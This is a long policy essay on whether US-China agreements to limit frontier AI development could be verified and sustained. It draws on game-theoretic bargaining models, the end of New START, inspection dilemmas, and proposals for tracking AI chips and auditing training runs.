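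In the model, punishers always recognise a cheat, so promises look more reliable than they would be between rival states. The model also counts only the developers' own losses from a disaster. If the public would suffer too, leaving open refusers unpunished could be dangerous even when the risk is low by the model's measure. Finally, the model assumes that developers learn by copying the most successful members of a large population, which two governments can't do.

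### If the first violation decides the contest

The main objection to relying on future rounds is that with AI there may not be any. If a rival could gain permanent supremacy through one secret training run, the threat of a race in later years would not deter it from trying, and the formula at the start of this section would not hold.

Many violations would bring only a partial or temporary lead. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower starts six months behind and secretly advances throughout a 36-month pause. It overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once ahead, the follower can no longer learn from the leader's work, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. The violation fails if winning means reaching that level first, but it could succeed if a temporary lead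 were enough, for example to sabotage the leader's data centres.

The disagreement can therefore be expressed as a probability. Let *q* be the chance that a violation gives the cheater an unanswerable advantage worth *T* in every later year. If it doesn't, the rival discovers it with probability *p* and can respond as before. The condition becomes

*p ≥ [((1 − δ)/δ + q) / (1 − q)] × (T − C)/(C − R)*.

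With a *δ* of 0.9, the required detection probability rises from 5 percent to 11 percent if *q* is 10 percent, and to 57 percent if *q* is 50 percent. If *q* is above about 65 percent, even the certainty of being discovered afterwards can't deter cheating. Nobody knows *q*, and governments that disagree about it will also disagree about whether an agreement can hold.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that the risk of disaster also affects whether rivals can sustain a safe pace. In one version of the model, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the delay and keeps it when the rival responds. If safety research advances half as fast as unrestrained development, a 12-month delay allows a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. At low risk, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, however short the delay. At intermediate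 risk, they can if the delay is short enough. At high risk, they can with any delay, because each would rather avoid disaster than take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. Their results apply to firms that fear the same disaster equally, but two governments may not.

Even a small lead may strain an agreement. Perkovich argues that a party becomes more interested in cheating or leaving when the military balance shifts against it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop unsafely. Two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, but also built up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, mutual safety paid more on average if that risk could exceed about 13 percent. A country that has just discovered a violation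 may thus be the next to abandon restraint, even if the violation did not decide the race.

### New START after the inspections stopped

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is a recent case of rivals who stopped cooperating on inspections but said they were still keeping the limits. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the data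 exchanges the treaty required. The United States then withheld its own data but did not leave the treaty.

WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington accused Russia of violating the treaty's inspection rules but never of exceeding its limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said American intelligence could tell whether Russia was keeping its promises. So the limits appear to have held for three years after the suspension, perhaps because each country expected the other to notice and match any build-up. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because the two countries may not have wanted many more deployed weapons in those years anyway.

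The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but according to his foreign policy aide, the United States never officially replied. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control now had to include China because its arsenal was growing rapidly. China refused, pointing out that its forces were much smaller.

China's growth made a two-country limit less valuable to Washington. If *C* in the example fell from 2.5 to 1.5 while the other payoffs stayed the same, the detection probability needed at a *δ* of 0.9 would rise from 5 to 38 percent.

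In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Russia's envoy in Geneva blaming Washington for New START's end (*New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). In November, Blinova (2026) reported in Sputnik that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That is a much weaker commitment than a limit on warheads.

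An AI agreement would probably not last as long without inspections. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. A limit agreed by the United States and China could also lose its value to both if a third country came close to matching their models.

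## Whether rivals will join: secrecy and private information

Inspections and penalties can only work if the rivals sign the agreement. In practice, each government knows things about its own prospects that the other doesn't, so joining is less simple than it looked in Gan's game, where both know that the race is worth 1.0 to each of them. A government with an excellent unreleased model expects to do well in a race and will ask for generous terms, but one with a mediocre model has an incentive to ask for the same terms, because its rival can't see the difference. Either may refuse inspections, since inspectors might find out how good its model is.

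### Turning any negotiation into honest reports

Rivals can bargain in many ways, such as exchanging offers, issuing ultimatums or sending a go-between. The revelation principle lets theorists study them all at once. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) explains the principle with a small example of a crisis.

Country 2 holds something worth 1, and country 1 can demand it. If country 1 does, country 2 gives in or resists. If country 2 resists, country 1 backs down or fights. Each country knows its own cost of war but not the other's. As an invented example, suppose each would win a war half the time and is equally likely to have a low cost of 0.2 or a high cost of 1.6.

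In equilibrium, country 1 always makes the demand, and country 2 resists only when its own cost is low. If country 2 resists, country 1 fights when its cost is low and backs down when its cost is high, so a high-cost country 1 is bluffing when it makes the demand.

A rule can replace the crisis. Each country privately reports its cost, and the rule carries out the moves that a country with that cost would have made in the crisis. The table lists the resulting payoffs, with country 1's first. The payoffs for war are for two countries whose costs really are low.

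| | Country 2 reports a low cost | Country 2 reports a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 reports a low cost** | War (0.3, 0.3) | Country 2 gives in (1, 0) |
| **Country 1 reports a high cost** | Country 1 backs down (0, 1) | Country 2 gives in (1, 0) |

If country 1 has a low cost, an honest report brings it 0.65 on average and a false one 0.5. If its cost is high, an honest report brings 0.5 and a false one −0.05, because the lie sometimes commits it to a war despite its high cost. Honesty is also better for country 2, whichever cost it has. The revelation principle guarantees this, because the rule already applies each country's best strategy on its behalf.

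The same conversion works for a negotiation with hundreds of moves. If each side has two possible costs, the result is always a table with four cells. So a theorist can prove that no negotiation can guarantee peace by checking only the tables in which neither side can gain by lying about its cost.

### Secret costs and secret strength

Fey and Ramsay use this method to derive results that hold under every bargaining procedure. In their model, two countries dispute something divisible worth 1 in total, and a country that fights gets its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. War is wasteful, so both countries would always prefer some peaceful division to fighting, but no court can enforce one. Either country can reject a proposal and fight, even at the last moment, and can base that decision on what the proposal revealed about its rival.

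If only the costs of fighting are secret, some procedures always prevent war. Suppose everyone knows that country 1 would win 60 percent of the time. An arbitrator can offer it 60 percent of the prize and offer country 2 the other 40 percent. Fighting would bring each country the same amount on average, minus its costs, so both accept, however high or low their costs are. Under a procedure that guarantees peace, a country with low costs can't get a better deal than it would with high costs. If it could, a country with high costs would pretend that its costs were low. Fey and Ramsay show that when costs can be as low as zero, a country can benefit from having low costs only under procedures that carry some risk of war.

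Secret strength is a harder problem because it changes what both sides can expect from fighting. Suppose two countries are dividing a prize worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and equals each win half the time, so a strong country expects to win 65 percent of the time. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, a strong country expects 0.55 from fighting and will refuse anything less. A procedure that always avoids war must give weak countries the same average share, or they would claim to be strong. It would therefore have to promise the two sides a total of 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth.

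In this example, a procedure can guarantee peace for every combination of strengths only if the two countries' costs of war add up to at least 0.3. If the total is lower, an outsider could make up the shortfall with a subsidy, which is 0.1 here, but Fey and Ramsay warn that the subsidy can come close to the value of the whole prize.

In an earlier paper, *Mechanism Design Goes to War*, Fey and Ramsay (2008) prove that settlements that add up to less than 1 never make guaranteed peace possible where full settlements could not. Such settlements could take something away from countries that claim to be strong, in the hope of discouraging weak ones from bluffing. This doesn't help because the strong countries still have to be satisfied and there is less to satisfy them with.

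In an AI agreement, a government's fear of a race resembles a cost of war. The quality of its secret models resembles strength, because it also affects how the rival would do in a race. The comparison is loose, since a race doesn't divide a fixed prize, but Gan's payoffs give a rough sense of scale. There, a race gives the two countries a total of 2.0 instead of 5.0, a loss of 60 percent, which is twice what the example requires. This is encouraging for governments that expect such losses, but a government that dismisses the risk of catastrophe will expect much smaller ones.

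Secret breakthroughs could still keep rivals from joining, because a government that has just made one has little reason to accept terms that suit everyone else. If only one country in ten is strong, but a strong country beats a weak one 95 percent of the time, the costs would have to reach 81 percent of the prize for every country to join.

### A mediator with no power to enforce

When no procedure can guarantee peace, the rivals can still look for the one that makes war least likely. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares two kinds of outsider, both of whom hear from each side in private. An arbitrator can then impose a settlement, while a mediator can only recommend one, which either side can reject and go to war.

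They find that the mediator prevents war exactly as often as the arbitrator. In an example that follows their formulas, two states are dividing something worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state gets 0.65 and the weak one gets 0.15. If they are equally strong, each gets 0.4. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects 0.525 from fighting, so it won't agree to an equal split, which would give it 0.5.

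The arbitrator's best plan is to split the prize equally between two weak states and to give a strong state 0.617 of it against a weak one. If both claim to be strong, he splits the prize equally one time in three and otherwise walks away, which leads to war. If he walked away less often, weak states would claim to be strong. The overall chance of war is 17 percent.

A mediator can't copy this plan, because a strong state offered 0.617 would learn that its rival is weak and fight for 0.65. So when a strong state faces a weak one, she offers the strong state 0.65 seven times out of nine and an equal split the other two times. A strong state offered half doesn't know whether its rival is weak or strong. Given how often she makes that offer in each case, the chance that the rival is weak is 40 percent. Fighting would then bring an average of 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5, no more than the offer,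 so the state accepts. Its average share against a weak rival is still 0.617, and the chance of war is still 17 percent.

The mediator succeeds because she withholds part of what she knows. If the two states announced their strength to each other, a weak state that told the truth would never get half against a strong one. Bluffing would therefore be more tempting, and it would take more wars between self-declared strong states to deter it. In the example, the chance of war rises to 21 percent. Hörner and colleagues see this as a possible reason why mediation is so common. Outsiders mediated 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 percent of those after 1990.

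The mediator must also be willing to give up. When both states say they are strong, she must walk away two times out of three, even though each would gladly accept half. A diplomat whose career depends on reaching agreements would find that hard. Hörner and colleagues concede that without a commitment to walk away, mediation may do no better than direct talks.

A neutral secretariat could mediate an AI agreement in this way, taking confidential statements about each side's models before proposing limits. Its files would be an obvious target for both countries' spies. A strong state that stole them would know when it was facing a weak rival and would reject the equal split.

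Openness about capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model competitors who can gain speed by giving up safety. They compare races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to their owners, or public. If public information shows that one competitor is far ahead, all of them can be careful, because a little more speed is unlikely to change who wins. But competitors have the strongest reason to cut corners when they learn that they are nearly level. An inspectorate might therefore do better to report whether each side is within the limits than to publish how good its models are.

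### Inspections that reveal too much

A government willing to accept limits may still refuse inspections, because what inspectors see could help its rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

Their model has one country that might arm and another that might respond by attacking or starting an arms race. In each period, the second country offers a settlement. The first decides whether to let inspectors in, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm in secret. Arming takes resources and may fail. Inspectors make the second country more likely to detect it. They sometimes miss a violation but never raise a false alarm. What they learn may also improve the second country's prospects in a conflict.

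Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than honor the agreement.

In Gan's game, the first requirement is a detection probability of at least 32 percent. For the second, suppose that inspections with a detection probability of *p* also raise the inspecting country's payoff from restarting the race to 1.0 + 3*p*. The country will prefer the agreement, worth 2.5, only if *p* is at most 50 percent, so any probability between 32 and 50 percent meets both requirements. If secrets leak twice as fast, so that restarting is worth 1.0 + 6*p*, the limit falls to 25 percent. The inspected country then can't safely allow the 32 percent that the other side needs, and no agreement is possible.

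Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections leaked nothing useful, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything. They would catch a cheating country at once, and its rival would be no worse off than if the two had never signed. But this result assumes that a secret effort has only a small chance of succeeding in any one period, which gives the other side time to react. Even perfect inspections would not be enough if a breakout could decide the contest immediately.

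How much secret information an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The material comes from a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Building the weapon is a small job that could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to search those bases and would see what else is there. This is another reason to keep large training runs in separate buildings.

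### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed otherwise. American intelligence couldn't settle the question from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so finding no evidence reassured nobody. Inspectors might have settled it, but the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Iraq blocked inspectors mostly at sites like these, and senior American officials took this as proof that it had weapons to hide.

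Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscripts could become soldiers quickly, so France insisted on inspections for any limit on land or air forces. Britain refused. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how low the stocks were, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

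Coe and Vaynman find the same concern in nearly every Cold War negotiation. When talks on the INF Treaty began in the early 1980s, the United States demanded the right to inspect missile sites anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories. In the second round of talks, they proposed intrusive inspections at only one production plant, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

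If the Soviet military exaggerated the danger, part of the apparent conflict between transparency and security was an excuse, which complicates the theory. Historians can't easily tell the excuse from the real conflict using the records of governments that wanted to say no. War on the Rocks gives a similar example from the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government thought it could defend at home, and neither came from an earthquake expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

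Iraq is the strongest of the three cases, because after the war investigators could see what inspectors would have found. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security, but even for Iraq that is a fairly confident conclusion.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

The INF sensor suggests a way out: letting inspectors learn one fact and nothing else. In cryptography, a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

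Suppose a country hands over a warhead for dismantling, and inspectors want to know whether it is real. They could fire neutrons through it and count how many come out at each point, but the pattern would reveal the design. So the owner secretly sets a starting count on each detector, chosen so that a real warhead would bring it to an agreed total, say 1,000. Where a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through, the detector starts at 700. If the warhead is real, the inspectors see about 1,000 at every detector. A fake that let 450 neutrons through at that point would bring the count there to 1,150.

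The owner could cheat by adjusting the detectors' head starts to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two identical sets of detectors. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the suspect warhead and which goes behind one they already know is real. If the owner has adjusted one set to suit a fake, that set has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead instead. After five rounds, the chance of cheating undetected is about 3 percent.

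The method still needs a warhead that everyone accepts as real, perhaps one that inspectors choose at random from missiles on duty. Glaser and his colleagues tested it in computer simulations, and a later experiment used patterns of metal cubes. The method is good evidence that the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe isn't inevitable, because better measurement can raise the chance of detection without leaking more information.

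AI chips could perhaps produce similar proofs that a training run stayed below a limit without exposing the code or data. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this may not protect a laboratory's secrets. A warhead check gives one answer about one object, whereas an AI agreement would produce many answers over years. Their timing alone might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps might show how often its chips fail. A rival could combine these records with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. It could also store them until better AI systems can analyse them, so no government can know today how much the records will reveal.

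The article therefore argues that an agreement should let the inspected country check what the other side collected and kept, but admits that nobody knows whether this can be done against a hostile state. Part of the problem has a simpler remedy. If every laboratory filed a report of the same length on the first of each month, whether or not it had trained anything, the timing of reports would reveal nothing. But a violation could then go unreported for up to a month, which matters if the other side has to respond quickly.

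### Rewards for joining and penalties for refusing

Better inspections don't help if a country expects to do well without an agreement. War on the Rocks points out that a leading country that believes its advantage will last has no reason to give its rival early warning. A country that is behind may object for a different reason. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place.

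Suppose that, for this reason, the trailing country values mutual compliance at only 1.4, and that it values the race at 1.6 because it hopes to catch up. It will stay out of the agreement. Its rival could offer members a benefit, such as access to chips, or threaten to make the race harder for a country that refuses to join. The Montreal Protocol did both, with a fund for poorer members and a trade ban on outsiders. In Fey and Ramsay's terms, a benefit works like a subsidy from a third party and a threat works like a higher cost of war. Either can make an agreement possible.

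The table shows how likely detection has to be under each approach, assuming a successful breakout is still worth 3.2 and a country caught cheating is treated like one that refused to join.

| | Complying | Racing | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inducement | 1.4 | 1.6 | The country stays out |
| Benefit of 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 88% |
| Threat of 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 90% |
| Benefit of 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 38% |
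| Threat of 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 64% |

A small inducement gets the country to sign, but inspectors would then have to catch almost every violation, because a country that barely prefers the agreement loses little if it ends. Among inducements large enough to get the country to join, a benefit always requires less inspection than a threat of the same size.

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten, and be ready, to throttle China's AI progress unless China agrees to a mutual slowdown. The most obvious target is China's supply of computing power. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, although the best Chinese models are only about six months behind.

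The threat of cutting off China's access to American chips will probably weaken with time. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, reported that Nvidia's H200 chip was about 30 percent more powerful than the best Chinese chip, and that Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. China may also prefer to do without American chips, which would weaken the threat further. After Washington decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China, Beijing told its companies to pause their orders and buy Chinese chips, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*.

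Still, Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes a US rule of November 2026 aimed at foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. So the US still has some access it can restrict, if the controls work. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the results of American chip controls patchy, partly because loopholes gave China time to stockpile memory chips, but says it is too early to call them a failure.

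China can also retaliate. According to GZERO Media, China did so effectively in the 2025 trade war, and President Trump backed down. Moreover, a threat persuades only if compliance removes it. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more chip controls whatever the two presidents agree. If Beijing believes the controls will tighten anyway, it gains nothing by accepting a slowdown to avoid them.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement. Chinese developers save time by learning from American models and copying methods that American laboratories have proven. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, and the United States would probably lose only part of its lead. In Gan's game, this would raise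 the payoff from waiting while the rival advances. If that payoff rose from 0.6 to more than 1.0, a government would no longer race just because it expected its rival to. But if the United States slowed down without an agreement, China would have even less reason to sign one.

The benefit China would value most is chips, but they also make a breakout easier. Phillips-Robins suggests selling limited numbers and using each shipment as leverage. Instalments suit an agreement well because a country that cheats loses later shipments, though it keeps the chips it already has.

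### What Washington and Beijing asked for

The United States and China had very different requests before the September 2026 summit. Tech Trenches, drawing on reports by Nikkei and Reuters, says the Americans wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks and wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. They also planned to complain that Chinese firms had copied American models by training on the models' answers. China's clearest request was for looser export controls, and it had separately sought relief from the limits on advanced memory chips.

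These positions left room for a trade, since China wanted something the United States could grant in stages. But the American list contained no limit on training or chips, so the trade would have rewarded China for cooperating against hackers, not for slowing down. The United States also didn't seem ready to concede much, since it issued the rule on foreign data centres shortly before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November.

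Each government was also restricting the other's models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wrote in July that American authorities were moving towards a ban on Chinese models in government and business, while Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall models from the American company Anthropic over alleged surveillance. He hoped that the dialogue would give both sides a way to stop. Governments would be just as suspicious of any monitoring device. A government won't install equipment that its rival built, because it might contain a hidden transmitter, and the rival won't trust readings from equipment that the government built itself.

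Building the equipment together might overcome this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, by Chinese and Western researchers, in November. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and explains how broad goals for AI could become specific, checkable claims. The researchers acknowledge that some of the methods are much less mature than others and that governments and companies would have to help test them. They don't speak for their governments, but such work could begin before either government has decided whether to accept a limit.

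## Verifying limits on computing power

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Nobody outside a data centre can see what its chips are calculating, so inspectors have to track the chips. They count each chip at the factory and register it at the site where its owner installs it. Owners declare how they use their chips, and inspectors check a sample of these declarations. Inspectors also have to search for undeclared sites.

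*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out most of this sequence, and later designs build on it. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit based the approach on nuclear inspections, because international inspectors have monitored nuclear plants for decades without closing them.

### Where each chip is

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record the serial number of every new AI chip before it leaves.

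In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose that owners register each chip and its location with a central regulator, and update the entry when they sell the chip. They estimate that governments could set up the registry within a year. Filling it would be harder, because it would also have to include millions of older chips, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central list to start from.

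One proposal is to track chips rather than data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so the size of a single building is becoming a worse guide to how much computing power its owner can combine.

Inspectors can confirm a registry entry by visiting the site and reading serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits as well established and highly effective, but also intrusive and expensive. Visits can still fail. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and staging an inspection to conceal it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test that the machines work. They also suggest requiring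 owners to send in randomly chosen chips at short notice, a check that export authorities don't yet use.

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. Inspectors would therefore need trusted servers close to every approved site. They would also need to know that the right chip had replied, which depends on a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect that key from a determined state.

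### What each chip has been doing

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip has been calculating. Shavit's answer relies on how developers train large models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and a large model has too many of them for one chip to hold. Each chip therefore holds a portion, which keeps changing during training.

In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software briefly pauses work at random moments to take a snapshot of the weights. The owner stores the snapshot, while the chip keeps only a *hash*, a short code calculated from the weights. It is practically impossible to find other weights that give the same code, so inspectors can later use the hash to confirm that a snapshot is genuine. The hash doesn't reveal the model.

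The owner also has to keep a *training transcript*, which contains the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages. When inspectors find a hash, they ask for the transcript of the run that produced it. If the transcript is accurate, repeating the training should produce nearly the same weights. The transcript also shows the number of operations the run used, which the limit restricts.

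Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat only parts of it. Suppose the transcript divides a run into 1,000 equal stretches, and the owner has falsified a tenth of them. Repeating 20 stretches at random would take 2 percent of the original computation and have an 88 percent chance of including at least one false stretch. Shavit left open whether inspectors could reliably recognise a false stretch by repeating it. Even an honest repetition won't match exactly, because chips differ slightly, and the owner will want the comparison done without handing over its data.

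Inspectors would also examine the sampled chips for physical damage. A state that owns a chip can probably defeat its built-in protections given unlimited time, but Shavit expected most such attacks to leave marks. The owner could send the chips to a neutral site for inspection, so that inspectors would never enter the data centre.

One problem Shavit could not solve is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no weights to record. Until inspectors can reliably recognise such work, some chips would need an exemption, and inspectors could verify the use of only those chips whose owner had agreed to monitoring.

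Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call *compute accounting* for dealing with whatever remains unexplained. A data centre lists everything its chips have done, lets inspectors verify the list, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. For example, a centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If inspectors verify 7.1 million of them, 100,000 remain unexplained. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, so those hours could hide at most 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 4 percent of the limit. However, 30 such centres would together have enough unexplained hours for a complete run, so inspectors have to add up these hours across a whole country.

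Scher and Thiergart's other main idea is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, but a chip that answers customers' questions sends out only text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only a slow connection from the group to the outside. The group could still serve customers, but it would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables and equipment, but not the code.

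### Six sources of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organised methods like these into six layers:

- security features in the chips, which can record what each chip does
- network taps, which copy the data that passes between chips
- sensors outside the chips, which measure things like electricity use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
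- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by governments

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and argue that a complete version of any one of them could verify an agreement by itself. Independence matters here for the same reason as when inspectors combined declared chip use with power readings. Three layers that each catch 30 percent of violations will together catch 66 percent if they are independent, but only 30 percent if they all miss the same violations.

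The layers that rely on chips, on outside equipment and on people seem to be independent. An engineer can report a secret project even if a chip is flawed, and a meter gives the same reading whether or not a loyal engineer stays silent. Layers within the same group are less independent. Network taps and sensors would probably both send their data to a secure computing cluster that both sides trust, so anyone who corrupted that cluster would weaken both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same staff, so a government that entrusts a secret project only to loyal people weakens both. Intelligence agencies also use human sources, but they can intercept communications without an insider's help.

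Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford published another large survey in 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, it includes two measures that Baker and colleagues leave out: inspections of chip factories and official approval of training runs before they start. Advance approval would simplify the inspectors' work because any large run without it would be a violation, and they would not have to repeat any of the training to establish that.

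### How many chips to check

Inspectors can detect a large training run by checking a random sample of chips, because the run uses many chips and evidence from one is enough. Suppose states have declared 20 million chips, 10,000 of them are training a forbidden model, and checking any one of those 10,000 would reveal the violation. Each random check has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. With 766 checks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 32 percent, the level that deters cheating in Gan's game. About 6,000 checks would raise the chance to 95 percent.

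Imperfect checks change these figures only slightly. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5 percent of the chips that spent a month on the forbidden run will have no snapshot of it. Inspectors would then need 806 checks instead of 766.

Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so 766 checks a month would take ten inspectors. Shavit's own estimate was higher because it was based on catching smaller runs with greater certainty. It would take about 232 inspectors to have a 90 percent chance of finding a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a month of its end, among 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about twice as many advanced AI chips as Shavit assumed, which would double the estimate. But if a 32 percent chance of detection is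 enough to deter violations, only about a sixth as many checks would be needed.

Two governments that expect AI to decide their future could easily afford a few hundred inspectors. But random checks can't find chips that are missing from the list, just as random visits can't find unlisted data centres. A list that covered 99 percent of the world's chips would still leave out about 200,000, twenty times the number used in the example violation.

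### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a limit into three problems: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, ensuring that new chips are monitored, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think governments could solve the first two with existing technology, if necessary by drastic means. Inspectors who doubt what a monitored site is doing can have its power cut off, and governments can stop production at a factory they can't track. This is an optimistic view of what two rival countries could achieve, because Koopmanschap and Barten set aside politics and law and don't ask how each country would confirm that the other was taking these steps.

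Hidden chips have no comparable remedy, since nobody can cut the power to a site they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI to show how many chips remain unlocated. Epoch searched for large data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. It found the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips, and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them.

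The 15 percent understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch looked only for large and visible sites. Unlike Epoch, governments could also demand sales records. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, 1.12 million are in Chinese hands, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest. They still think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

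Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's help. They seem reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

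Data centres below that size are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more of them. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. A 0.1-megawatt site uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. This all assumes that nobody is hiding a site. If a government tries to, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

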